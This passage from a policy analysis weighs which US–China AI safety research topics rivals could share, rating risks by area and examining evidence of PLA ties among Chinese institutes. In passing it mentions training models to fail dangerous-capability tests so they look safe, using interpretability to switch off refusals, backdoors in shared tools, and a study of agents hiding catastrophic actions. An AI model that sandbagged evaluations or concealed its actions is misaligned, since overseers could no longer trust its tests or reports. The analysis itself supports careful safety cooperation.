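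Federal agencies have moved faster than Congress. The National Science Foundation, a major funder of university research, replaced case-by-case approval with a full ban on working with restricted entities, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*. The Pentagon told 30 universities to audit their foreign ties, which led to more than 80 termination-related actions. Some were precautionary and involved institutions not on the Pentagon's list, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Announces Research Security Mitigation Results From Academic Institutions*.

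### American laboratories have defense ties too

In 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. The 2026 defense act directs the defense secretary to establish at least one institute for national security AI at a university, as the Association of American Universities notes. The US military also helped fund some of the research that the Human Rights Foundation criticizes. For example, the US Office of Naval Research supported Carnegie Mellon University's work with Zhejiang Lab on tracking people in crowds.

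If defense ties alone disqualified a partner, Chinese scientists would have the same reason to refuse to work with most leading American AI companies. Many of the people best able to test advanced models could then never share their findings with their counterparts in the other country. This defeats the simplest case for refusal, that a military contract or an entry on a list is enough to rule out a partner.

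Stoff argues that China's talent programs differ in method and scale from other countries' efforts to attract scientists. He also notes that the Chinese state directs the scientists it recruits, under its own contracts and laws. Some Western institutions play down the programs because most countries try to attract scientists, which he calls "mirror imaging". Opponents of contact can make a similar argument about defense work by pointing to differences in compulsion, openness and the courts.

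An American company can turn down a defense contract and can sue if the government tries to force it to accept, whereas a Chinese institute has no independent court to protect it from the Party or the PLA. The contrast is not absolute, since the Defense Production Act lets the US president require companies to put government orders first. The Shanghai alloys laboratory also needed little pressure to cooperate.

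The evidence for a difference in openness is stronger. American researchers acknowledged their military funding in published papers, where the foundation's investigators could read about it. Kharon had to reconstruct the Shanghai laboratory's work by comparing Chinese-language sources that often left out or disguised words such as "weapon". American institutions also conceal things. Stanford University paid $1.9 million to settle allegations that it had failed to disclose foreign funding in 16 grant proposals. But the US government could bring a legal claim against Stanford, whereas Stoff knew of no policy for penalizing the Chinese universities that sent NIH false letters.

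The reply partly succeeds. A Chinese institute's assurance that joint work will stay civilian deserves less trust than the same assurance from an American company. That difference justifies stricter limits on shared data, code and model access, but it is a much weaker reason to refuse a conversation in which little of military value is shared. The reply also wouldn't reassure a Chinese scientist, because American courts wouldn't stop the Pentagon from using what that scientist had shared.

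American officials also have a simpler reply that doesn't depend on courts or disclosure. Unlike the Pentagon, the PLA is a potential enemy of the United States, so Washington has good reason to withhold anything that would strengthen it, however open the Chinese institutes become. A government that doesn't regard China as a military rival has less reason to accept this argument.

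## The case for cooperating on selected subjects only

Some kinds of AI safety work contain almost nothing an army could use, so American officials can keep useful knowledge from the PLA without refusing all contact with Chinese institutes. Several researchers would therefore judge each proposal by what would be shared and who the partner is, rather than apply one rule to all cooperation. The same institute might then be a good partner for defining an "AI incident" but a bad one for testing whether a model can help make a pathogen.

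### A ranking of research areas

The most detailed version of this position is *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), by Bucknall, Siddiqui and 20 colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Scott Singer. They point out that joint work is already common. China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest foreign source of co-authors for American AI safety researchers and has stayed ahead. Existing guidance for scientists covers checks on a partner's identity and military links, but rarely the details of a particular technology.

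The paper considers four ways joint safety research might harm a participating country. The research might make AI systems everywhere more capable, including in dangerous ways. It might help a rival catch up. It might expose secrets about things other than AI, since two countries that study how AI could attack digital infrastructure may have to describe their own networks. And a partner might use its access to do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

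Bucknall and colleagues rated four research areas against these harms: verification, protocols, infrastructure and evaluations. Verification means checking a claim about an AI system or the computers behind it, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. Protocols are written procedures, such as rules for reporting incidents. Infrastructure covers shared software and computers.

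| Area | Raises AI abilities everywhere | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

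The researchers concluded that verification and protocols are the best subjects for rivals to cooperate on, although they did not advise against cooperating on the other two. The ratings are the researchers' own judgments and don't account for how much good each kind of work would do. All the authors work at Western institutions, and a Chinese scientist might well see more danger in letting foreigners inspect data centers.

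The ratings also depend on how carefully the partners choose topics within each area, which probably matters more than the choice of area. Protocols are rated safe partly because the partners could leave out anything that touches national security. According to the paper, they could do the same with evaluations by testing models for bias or falsehoods and avoiding tests related to weapons. A test of whether a model can plan a chemical attack would interest an army, unlike a test of whether it repeats common misconceptions.

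### What the two governments might discuss

*Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 40 American and Chinese policy and company documents to find subjects that both governments already care about. It recommends talks on evaluations, on red lines that AI systems should not cross, and on keeping powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorists. It also suggests keeping talks on standards away from national security. Bucknall and colleagues rated evaluations as riskier than protocols, but the two papers are compatible if officials discuss how they test models without sharing the tests themselves.

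US officials have chosen similar subjects. In May 2026 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would set up a protocol "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In November he said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. "Best practices" could mean a talk about how to grade a model's answers, or the prompts that get a model to reveal what it knows about explosives.

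A subject both governments agree on isn't necessarily a safe one. Wang's *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue* presents the views of Tsinghua researchers who expected more from subjects outside defense, including the use of AI against crime and terrorism. American and Chinese police might find that easy to discuss, but anyone worried about complicity in repression would put it near the bottom of the list.

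### What a military would gain

A shared vocabulary has almost no military value. If American and Chinese institutes agree on what counts as an AI incident, they can interpret each other's reports correctly without learning how to build anything. Reports of actual incidents are more sensitive because they can reveal an unfixed security flaw or how defenders detected an intrusion.

Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 to create an AI incident channel. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo suggested that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely reason to use it. He thought the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information. The White House has not specified which incidents would qualify or what each side would disclose, according to InfoCom's Greek report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι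 επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). A notice could give the time, the damage and the type of system while leaving out the method of attack. But during an ongoing attack, the method may be what the other side most needs to know.

Research on verification reveals little about how to make a better model, because verification tests a claim that somebody has already made. An inspector who confirms that a company trained a model on a dataset it has already named learns much less than one who has to find out what data the company used. An army would gain more from inspections of data centers, where visitors could see the hardware and the security systems. As a model for limiting what inspectors learn, Bucknall and colleagues cite the Open Skies Treaty, which lets members fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory to survey it, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution.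 A dishonest partner could also build a flaw into the verification tools that lets it cheat and still pass inspections. To guard against this, Bucknall and colleagues propose developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

General evaluation methods, such as better statistics and ways to detect that a model saw the test questions during training, would help an army judge its own systems before using them. The sensitive part is elicitation, which means getting a model to perform at its best. For instance, telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved performance on many tasks. Testers use this instruction to find a model's limits, and developers have built it into some reasoning models.

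The content of dangerous-capability tests would help a military more directly. Specialists in biology, chemistry or hacking write the questions, and a good question shows which steps they consider difficult. A test that produces a score also gives anyone who wants a dangerous model a target. A large military already employs such specialists, so the greater danger may be that the questions leak from it to a group that has none.

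Bucknall and colleagues did not rate alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developers intend. They do mention its best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, as a safety technique that also improves performance. In this method, people compare a model's answers, and training steers the model toward the ones they prefer. This training could make an army's systems more obedient, and could also teach a model to refuse political questions. The basic method is public, so a joint project would mostly add data and practical skill. Selecting by subject works badly here because the same improvement often makes a model both safer and more useful to an army.

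The paper also leaves out interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behavior from its internal workings. An army could use this research to learn why a system fails, or to look for hidden flaws in a model that someone else built. Methods that locate the part of a model responsible for refusing dangerous requests can also help someone switch the refusals off. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* reports that Shanghai AI Laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, described interpretability in 2024 as part of the next stage of safety research, so foreign partners may well receive proposals on it. Work on models that anyone can download seems fairly safe to share. Work on an unreleased model requires access to that model, so it is at least as sensitive as the access itself.

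### Comparing tests of biological-weapons knowledge

Suppose a British institute and a Chinese one each have a private set of questions to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. They want to know whether their results agree, and they can choose how much information to exchange to find out.

The institutes could start by comparing risk categories, checking whether both sets of questions cover obtaining, growing and spreading a pathogen. An institute with no questions on one of these stages would discover the gap. These broad categories are not secret, but a list of fifty narrow steps would be, because it would show where specialists expect weapon-makers to fail.

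The protocol, meaning how the testers run and mark the test, comes next. The institutes would want to know whether the model could search the internet, whether the testers had switched off its safeguards, and how well human biologists did on the same questions. The number of attempts also matters, because a model with a 20 percent chance of answering correctly on each independent try has about an 89 percent chance of getting at least one right answer in ten tries. Two institutes that count attempts differently could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

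All of this is fairly safe to share except the elicitation methods, which are the prompts and extra training that draw out a model's knowledge of pathogens. If the institutes keep these methods private, a low score may only mean that one team was worse at drawing out answers. The institutes could check for this by comparing their teams on harmless biology questions.

Sharing scores is more delicate. A weapons program would learn little from the overall score of a model that anyone can download, but it would learn more from a breakdown. A model that scores 60 percent on a test with two equal parts might have scored 60 on both, or 95 on one and 25 on the other. From the uneven result, a weapons program could learn which specialist it could do without. Scores for an unreleased model also reveal what its developer has achieved. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) calls this "unintended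 capabilities disclosure" and lists it as one of two dangers of unofficial talks on AI, along with spreading knowledge about how to build more dangerous systems.

The institutes could learn a good deal while sharing less. Each could test the same five outdated open models, which no weapons program would choose, on its own questions and report only how the models ranked. Five models can be ranked in 120 ways, so identical rankings would be unlikely to occur by chance. They might still show only that stronger models do better at everything. To rule that out, the institutes would also need an ordinary biology test that ranked the models differently.

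The danger rises sharply if they exchange the questions and answers. The answer key to a good test of this kind is close to a set of instructions, and nobody can take it back once it is shared. Sharing the questions can also ruin the test, because a developer who has them can train a model to do well on them, or to fail them and look safe. Running the test in a protected computing environment that hides the questions from the model's owner might avoid this problem. Bucknall and colleagues report that early trials suggest such environments can work. But governments would have to trust them. Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* makes the same point about privacy-protecting methods for sharing climate and health data.

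The last level is access to the models themselves. The British institute can download an open Chinese model without asking anyone, so the Chinese side has less to offer and the owners of closed Western models have more to lose. Ordinary paid access would teach the Chinese institute no more than any other customer learns. Access without safeguards could give it the dangerous answers directly, and a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would let it run the model for any purpose. Bucknall and colleagues find some reassurance in the fact that a partner probably could not misuse joint testing unnoticed. This is more reassuring about tampering than about copying, because detecting a theft does not recover the stolen copy.

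A cautious institute could therefore share broad categories, most of the protocol, and the rankings of old open models, but withhold the rest. An American partner would also have to check whether any of the material needed an export license.

### Choosing partners by function

The safety of an exchange also depends on who receives the material. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, matched Chinese bodies to the main jobs of the British and American AI safety institutes. It recommended CAICT for evaluations, and Shanghai AI Laboratory for technical research, evaluations and international cooperation. It recommended TC260, the national committee behind China's AI Safety Governance Framework, for standards, and advised foreigners to seek out the people there who had worked on AI safety. It recommended BAAI and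 Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance only for international cooperation.

Under this arrangement, BAAI could host a conference without receiving a sensitive test. But BAAI also trains large models, and its researchers can use what they hear at a conference in their own work, because a partner's function limits only what foreigners send it.

The review included only bodies with close links to the Chinese government, but military work was not a criterion. It did discuss military ties in the case of Peng Cheng Laboratory, which it described as one of China's main "cyber ranges", where people practice attacking and defending simulated networks. The laboratory also formally collaborates with the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. Elmgren and Guest noted that this background might make it well placed to test AI's hacking abilities, but warned that some of its work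 was probably for cyber offense. A foreign institute that chose partners by function alone could therefore pick the one with the most use for a dangerous test.

*Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a review by the think tank IAPS, recommended BAAI but did not discuss defense work in its profile of the institute. The US government added BAAI to its Entity List for such work in March 2025. In August 2025, IAPS added a note to the web version directing readers to CnAISDA, but it did not revisit its recommendation of BAAI.

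The review treated surveillance and censorship unevenly. It judged the Cyberspace Administration of China an undesirable partner because of its central role in censorship, even though the agency can stop a model from reaching the public. Yet it recommended Shanghai AI Laboratory, while noting that some of the laboratory's staff also had ties to SenseTime, which Washington has sanctioned over surveillance in Xinjiang. It did not try to measure this overlap. It also reported that the laboratory had worked with a SenseTime subsidiary and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs China's police, to draft a guide to testing AI models.

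Elmgren and Guest warned readers not to take their choices as blanket approval. A stricter version of their method would include checking for military, police and censorship work in every case, then comparing the findings with the material in question. For example, the guide's co-authors would matter a good deal in a project on detecting forbidden requests but very little in one on defining an AI incident.

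### Whether the safe subjects matter

One objection to this position is that the subjects it allows are too trivial to reduce any serious risk. The way researchers select topics gives the objection some support. Oxford Martin School's *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, the report version of Siddiqui and colleagues' study, explains that it excluded subjects either side would find too sensitive. Such a search will tend to find subjects on which agreement requires little compromise. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down AI Safety* argues that discussing broad principles isn't enough to deal with AI risks and that talks should also address distinct dangers.

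Some of the safe subjects are specific and important. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that an incident channel would probably cover cases such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A prompt warning could help the victims and prevent the kind of misunderstanding that worries Xiao Qian, without any exchange of research.

Standards can also affect what Chinese companies test. In February 2024, TC260's guidance on testing generative AI encouraged companies to consider "long-term risks" such as deception by models, though it set no tests for them. In May, a draft of the more authoritative national standard omitted the passage. If foreign specialists persuaded the committee to require such tests, they could influence many companies at once and would give the PLA nothing, because the standard could specify what to test without including the test questions.

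Verification research would take longer to pay off. Governments are unlikely to accept limits on AI that they can't check, so any serious agreement would need methods that both sides trust, and those methods are immature. Bucknall and colleagues describe existing techniques for proving that software meets its specification as inadequate for language models, and work on checking the use of computing power has barely begun. Such an agreement may also never be reached. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship could support.

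The objection is therefore right that cooperation on these subjects would not reveal whether a particular unreleased Chinese model is dangerous, which is perhaps what a foreign government would most like to know.

### Whether the boundary will hold

The opposite objection is that cooperation on safe subjects will spread to unsafe ones. In the example of the two institutes, this could happen once they have compared rankings. They will want to know why the rankings differ, and to find out they would have to share scores and then test questions. Each step would make the comparison more useful but also more dangerous.

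Partners can control which files they exchange, such as a set of questions or a copy of a model, more easily than what their specialists say to each other. The practical know-how that worries Jeffrey Stoff can pass between two specialists informally, and no agenda will wholly prevent that. People can also misjudge what is sensitive. Few officials would have thought to withhold the phrase "think step by step", which improved models' reasoning when added to a prompt. Bucknall and colleagues add that precautions can become inadequate as a technology grows more important, as happened with nuclear research, so partners would have to keep reviewing their lists of permitted subjects.

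The simplest safeguard is to exchange only what both partners are willing to publish. The PLA could read the results, but so could everyone else, so the foreign partner would have given it no special advantage. This rule suits shared vocabulary, protocols and verification tools, but not incident warnings or detailed results of biological tests, which nobody should publish. Those exchanges need a reviewer with no stake in keeping the project going.

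Politics can also bring in subjects that the partners meant to leave out. According to a commentary on China-US Focus, official AI talks tend to stall over technology restrictions and sanctions. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy suggested in May 2026 that leaving chip exports to separate meetings might create a better atmosphere. Kimmel likewise advised the two governments to start with the most tractable areas, perhaps with a working group on one or two of them, as they did in 2024 on nuclear command and control.

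No limit on subjects will hold perfectly, so the harm a failure would do matters as much as its likelihood. When a meeting about incident definitions strays off topic, someone may reveal too much about a system's weaknesses, but the owner can often fix them. The other side would permanently keep whatever it learned from a joint biological test that went too far.

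## How much is known about the defense links

To choose Chinese partners carefully, a foreign institute first has to find out which ones work for the military. The public evidence is uneven. Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, both founding members of CnAISDA, are listed in PLA purchasing records as winners of AI contracts. The US government has accused BAAI of military ties but has not published its evidence.

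### Ranking the evidence

A contract with the PLA is the best public evidence of a defense link, because the military itself names the seller and usually describes what it bought. Joint work with a military unit, such as a co-written paper or a formal partnership, is somewhat weaker evidence, because it proves contact but the subject may be harmless. Shared staff or funding is weaker still, since a director who comes from a defense company brings contacts but not necessarily military work.

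A government's accusation is harder to rank as evidence. Officials may have seen intercepted messages or shipping records that outside researchers never will, so their evidence could be stronger than a contract notice. But outsiders can't check it, and the US government has other reasons to want to slow Chinese AI. The accusation therefore ranks below any evidence the public can read, although someone who trusts the government's process could reasonably rank it higher.

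The weakest evidence of defense links is a general legal duty. According to NTD's *Western Universities Freely Share AI Research With Chinese Labs* (2025), researchers caution that Chinese national security laws oblige even institutions without open state backing to share intelligence with the state. Such a duty would apply to a private company as much as to BAAI, so it doesn't help anyone choose between institutes, though it is a good reason to be careful about sending anything sensitive to China.

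This ranking measures how sure an outsider can be that a link exists, not how dangerous the link is. A small contract for translation software would be certain but fairly unimportant, while a secret weapons project might leave no public trace.

### Contracts with the PLA

The most systematic evidence comes from *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, by McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They collected 2,857 AI-related award notices that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, which named 1,560 winners. For the 338 organizations that won at least two contracts, they also looked up ownership and history on official websites and in business registration records.

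The notices were found through a keyword search, and a language model then classified each purchase as AI-related or not. A person decided the cases where the two methods disagreed. The definition of "AI-related" is broad and includes drones, data collection and some virtual reality systems, so a contract in the set doesn't necessarily involve an advanced model.

The top contract winners were established defense suppliers. The defense conglomerate China Electronics Technology Group (CETC) won 90 contracts, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates won 92, and the "Seven Sons of National Defense", seven universities with especially close military ties, won 114 in total. But almost three-quarters of the 338 repeat winners were companies that reported no state ownership, and several ordinary civilian universities also won contracts.

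Tsinghua won seven contracts. One was for software that generates virtual targets for drones, which McFaul and colleagues think may help stress-test targeting systems. Another was for a prototype that models how several AI agents work together. The Institute of Automation won five, including one for algorithms that process audio and one for an AI study of magnetic anomalies, which navies use to look for submarines. It also holds patents on drone clustering and air combat algorithms.

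These contracts show that the PLA pays civilian researchers for some of the skills that AI safety work requires. Beijing Jiao Tong University, which is not a member of CnAISDA, won a contract for a module to analyze uncertainty in deep reinforcement learning (training AI by trial and error) and an environment for verifying it. McFaul and colleagues interpret this as probable support for testing how robust certain systems are. A safety researcher might describe a project in very similar terms. The notices are therefore evidence of the PLA's interest in evaluation methods, but they don't show that any foreign partner contributed to the work.

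Priced contracts that went to research institutions averaged about $161,000, less than a quarter of the average for state-owned companies. Seven contracts of that size would be a small part of the budget of a university like Tsinghua. But the university also has defense links through cooperation agreements it signed with two aerospace and missile conglomerates.

A bigger difficulty is that the records identify the university or institute, not the team. Tsinghua's engineers may have written the drone software without meeting Xue Lan, who runs its institute for AI policy. Zeng Yi may likewise never have met his colleagues at the Institute of Automation who study magnetic signals. A contract is a good reason to ask what a particular laboratory does, but it doesn't by itself show that everyone at the university works for the PLA, or that safety research would reach the people who do.

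McFaul and colleagues did not publish a full list of contract winners, and Tsinghua and the Institute of Automation are the only CnAISDA members they discuss in their account of the civilian universities and the academy's institutes. So the study does not show whether BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT or CCID won any contracts. More than 1,200 organizations won a single contract, and the researchers did not profile them individually.

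### Shanghai Jiao Tong University

Shanghai Jiao Tong University is the best-documented case among the civilian universities. It won 15 of the AI-related contracts, about twice as many as Tsinghua. One, published in November 2023, was for research on a "bidirectional control method" for a decision-making neural network. The title is vague and might describe a way of keeping a human in charge. The university has signed research agreements with state-owned makers of military aircraft and warships, and in a 2022 speech its president praised its work to promote military-civil fusion.

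Several kinds of evidence therefore agree, and the university's light-alloys laboratory had made parts for a hypersonic vehicle a decade earlier, so the 15 contracts are unlikely to be a clerical error. In September 2024, a congressional committee's report cited the university's defense ties. After the report, the University of Michigan ended its partnership with the university, and the University of California, Berkeley, ended its partnership with Tsinghua.

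Shanghai Jiao Tong is not a member of CnAISDA, but it helped to found SAIRI, and its researchers work with people at Shanghai AI Laboratory. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) describes one of their joint papers, on X-Boundary, a method that separates harmful from harmless behavior inside a language model so that users can't talk the model into giving dangerous help over several turns of conversation. The paper is very weak evidence of what work, if any, Shanghai AI Laboratory does for the PLA, although it would make the laboratory a military partner under a rule that counted every co-author of a PLA contractor as one.

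### Services, partners and a borrowed director

Singer and colleagues reported that CCID provides services to the military industry, based on CCID's own description of its work. The link is fairly certain because CCID itself advertises these services. But its customers are defense companies, not necessarily the PLA, and nothing in the description concerns AI, so the link may have little to do with CCID's role in CnAISDA.

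The evidence on Zhejiang Lab and SAIRI comes mostly from Strategy Risks' December 2025 study, *Shared Labs, Shared Harm*. The Human Rights Foundation, which sponsored the study, says in its summary that Zhejiang Lab partners with six PLA institutes, but doesn't name them or describe what the partners do together. SAIRI's defense link is mainly through its director, Lu Jun of CETC. This link is more worrying than, say, having a retired officer on an advisory board, because CETC won more AI-related PLA contracts than any other state-owned company in the CSET data. But it isn't evidence of any specific project that SAIRI carried out for the military.

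NTD, an American broadcaster strongly critical of the Chinese government, gave a fuller account of the study. It reported that SAIRI helped develop an AI-assisted shooting training system in 2023, but did not say whether the users were soldiers, police officers or athletes. SAIRI's other partners include a Ministry of Public Security research institute that works on technical surveillance and digital forensics, which is evidence of police work but not of weapons work.

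The two laboratories published about 11,000 papers between 2020 and August 2025, of which about 3,000 had overseas co-authors. Papers involving SAIRI acknowledged funding from the US National Science Foundation 13 times, the National Institutes of Health three times and the Office of Naval Research once. In Britain, a public funding agency gave $13 million to a University of Bath program that listed Zhejiang Lab as an international partner. Western public money therefore supported research in which the laboratories took part, though the laboratories rarely received it directly.

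The figures can't show how much of the research had a military use. Strategy Risks argues that the danger comes from the laboratories' ties to state defense bodies, not from the projects' stated purposes. On that reasoning, any joint paper could count as a risk. One of the study's examples is AlphaTracker, which the foundation's summary describes as able to monitor "individuals in crowded or obscured settings". NTD described it as a tool for analyzing animal behavior. Software that follows one mouse among several might help track a person in a crowd, but someone would have to adapt it and show that it worked.

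Strategy Risks examined two laboratories chosen for their explicit ties to the state or the military, so its results can't show how common such ties are among Chinese AI institutes in general. It regards the two as typical of a wider system of state laboratories. They may be typical, but two cases chosen this way are poor evidence for it. The study's sponsor also campaigns against the practices that the study describes. That is no reason to reject the paper counts, which other researchers could repeat, but it is a reason to check how Strategy Risks decided that a technology served surveillance.

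### How common links are in joint research

MERICS's *AI entanglements*, a larger study funded by the German foreign ministry, suggests that military links of some kind are very common in Chinese AI research. It examined 36,951 English-language AI papers from 2017 to 2022 with at least one author in China and one in Europe. About 47 percent had a British co-author. In 16,386 of the papers (44 percent), at least one Chinese author belonged to an institution that the military controls or has close ties to.

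Finding a defense link doesn't distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary one, because nearly half of all joint papers have such a link. MERICS makes much the same point, noting that many papers with such institutions dealt with medicine or the environment. Only seven papers in the whole set disclosed money from China's National Defense Basic Scientific Research Program. That figure understates military funding, because about half the papers named no funder and the PLA has other ways to pay for research. Even so, the count can be seven papers or 16,386, depending on the measure used.

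MERICS looked for the riskier projects by searching for subjects such as target tracking and face recognition, then checking the results against a list of Chinese institutions of particular concern in each field. In one of the clear cases it found, a researcher at the German military's university in Munich published a 2022 paper with the PLA Information Engineering University on identifying buildings in satellite and aerial images. MERICS noted that machine learning of this kind is one requirement for automated targeting.

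The annex to *AI Entanglements* (Arcesati, Chang and colleagues, 2023) also lists papers by the Institute of Automation that raise concerns about surveillance. One, written with Finland's University of Oulu, was on detecting attempts to fool a face recognition camera, for example with a photograph. Its authors included researchers from Northwestern Polytechnical University, one of the Seven Sons and the winner of 33 contracts in the CSET data. This joint work with a defense university adds to the evidence from the Institute of Automation's own contracts. But the same research could protect bank customers from fraud or make police checkpoints harder to evade.

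The database behind the count by Arcesati and colleagues often credits a university with everything its divisions publish, which hides the difference between civilian and military laboratories on the same campus. They excluded papers with more than 20 authors. They also had to decide which institutions counted as close to the military, and they left out Tsinghua, although MERICS says it does important military AI research and trains PLA students in computer science. Including Tsinghua would have raised the 44 percent figure, perhaps considerably. The figures also don't measure safety research, because the search covered AI in general and ended before most of the institutes had published much on safety.

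### The accusation against BAAI

The End-User Review Committee decided to list BAAI. The Department of Commerce chairs the committee, which also includes officials from the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury. The committee can add an organization to the Entity List by majority vote, but removing one requires a unanimous vote. One department could therefore keep BAAI on the list even if all the others came to think the listing was a mistake. The published rule doesn't record how the departments voted.

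The committee needs "reasonable cause to believe", based on "specific and articulable facts", that an organization has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or that there is a significant risk it will. This is far below the standard of proof in a criminal trial, which makes sense for a measure meant to prevent harm. The law also lets the Bureau of Industry and Security list an organization without advance notice or public comment, so BAAI had no public opportunity to respond before its listing took effect.

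The committee found that BAAI and a company called Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology had acquired or tried to acquire American items to support China's military modernization, which is a claim about past conduct and not only future risk. It said that "these entities" had developed large AI models and advanced computing chips "for defense purposes". The rule gives no date, customer, contract or product. If the committee followed its own standard, it must have had some specific facts, but it published none of them.

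The charge covers both organizations together and doesn't specify which of them did what. BAAI, which is well known for its models, may have built the models while the company designed the chips, or each may have done both. The rule lists the company on the same floor of the same Beijing building as one of BAAI's offices, in a room with a nearly identical number. This suggests a connection, but BAAI may have owned the company, rented space to it or just been its neighbor.

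The Bureau of Industry and Security also described the case in milder terms in its press release about the listings, *Commerce Further Restricts China's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025). It said that all 12 organizations in the rule had developed AI, supercomputers or chips for Chinese users "with close ties" to the military-industrial complex. Work for a customer that also supplies the PLA is not necessarily defense work. Shanghai Jiao Tong University, for instance, would probably count as a customer with close ties even if it wanted a model for teaching. The press release may only be a loose summary of all 12 cases, but it leaves more doubt about what BAAI is supposed to have done.

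BAAI called the listing a "mistake" and demanded that Washington revoke it, Chen reported for the South China Morning Post in *Beijing research lab says inclusion on export control list undermines global AI cooperation*. It also pointed to its non-profit status and its open release of results. The remarks Chen quoted do not answer the specific charge. They neither deny that BAAI had worked for a military customer nor explain the mention of chips.

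Anyone, including the PLA, can download BAAI's models, so military use of one would not prove that BAAI had helped. BAAI's public releases also don't rule out the possibility that it built another model for a military customer. Its non-profit status doesn't rule out military work either, since universities are non-profits and several of them sell to the PLA.

Independent researchers have not resolved the question. Singer and colleagues treated the listing as a possible obstacle to contact with CnAISDA and did not examine whether the accusation was true. Without a full list of winners, the CSET data neither support nor weaken it. A contract notice, a paper written with a PLA unit or a patent with a military co-owner would give outsiders evidence they could check. BAAI could help its case by publishing a list of its funders and customers, though it couldn't easily prove the list was complete.

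The accusation deserves some weight because several departments considered it and were supposed to have facts in front of them, but it would be a mistake to report it as established fact. An American laboratory deciding whether to send BAAI a sensitive test has good reason to be cautious. The rule does not show whether BAAI's safety researchers have ever worked on a weapon.

### The evidence institute by institute

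The table gives the strongest evidence for each institute, leaving out the legal duty that applies to them all. Its last column covers the Entity List and two Pentagon lists. The 1260H list names Chinese military companies that operate in the United States, and the Section 1286 list names foreign institutions that the Pentagon considers risky research partners. A blank in the last column means the institute's current status is unconfirmed, not that it is absent from all three lists.

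| Institute | Strongest public evidence | Kind of evidence | Confirmed US listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | Seven AI-related PLA contracts, 2023–24 (McFaul and colleagues) | Military contract | |
| Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Five AI-related PLA contracts, 2023–24 (McFaul and colleagues) | Military contract | |
| Peng Cheng Laboratory | Formal collaboration with the PLA's National University of Defense Technology (Elmgren and Guest) | Joint work | |
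| Zhejiang Lab | Partnerships with six PLA institutes (Human Rights Foundation) | Joint work | |
| CCID | Testing and other services for the military industry (Singer and colleagues) | Joint work, with companies | |
| SAIRI | Director from the defense conglomerate CETC (Human Rights Foundation) | Shared staff | |
| BAAI | Charge of developing models and chips "for defense purposes" (Bureau of Industry and Security) | Government accusation | Entity List, since March 2025 |
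| Shanghai AI Laboratory | | | |
| CAICT | | | |
| Peking University | | | |
| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | | | |

BAAI ranks near the bottom because outsiders can check so little of the case against it, even though it is the only institute in the table with a confirmed listing. If the US government published a contract, BAAI would move to the top. Tsinghua ranks at the top partly because of its size, since a university that does research in most fields has more chances to win a military contract than a specialized laboratory.

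The institutes with empty rows have some ties to the others. Andrew Yao leads both the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and a Tsinghua institute, and people from the two have published together. In one paper, which Concordia AI summarized, they tested whether AI agents in simulated crises such as wars would choose catastrophic actions and then hide what they had done. CAICT and CCID belong to the same ministry, which also oversees the Seven Sons. Shanghai AI Laboratory helped draft a testing guide with a police research institute. None of this is evidence of work for the PLA.

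Absence from open sources proves little, however. The CSET study covered only public notices and was missing some contracts from the first four months of 2023. The notices that gave a price totaled $535.5 million, a tiny fraction of China's military spending. Classified purchases, presumably the most important ones, do not appear. A later CSET study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), examined thousands of the PLA's public requests for proposals from the same two years. These requests show what the PLA wants in areas like command, surveillance and targeting, but they are issued before any supplier has won the work.

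Existing risk ratings have also missed some suppliers. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, rates Chinese universities by the risk that they do defense work. Of the 51 universities that won at least two contracts in the CSET data, it had rated 29 as high or very high risk, including Tsinghua, but eight were missing from its tracker. East China Normal University won five AI-related contracts, including one for software to help unmanned vehicles interpret their surroundings, although the institute had rated it as low risk.

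US lists leave similar gaps. McFaul and colleagues found that the vast majority of the research institutions and private companies in their data were not subject to US sanctions. A foreign institute that only checked the lists would have missed most of these suppliers. Searching Chinese procurement notices for the particular laboratory and asking its director about military customers would take longer but probably reveal more.

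## What US listings forbid and what they discourage

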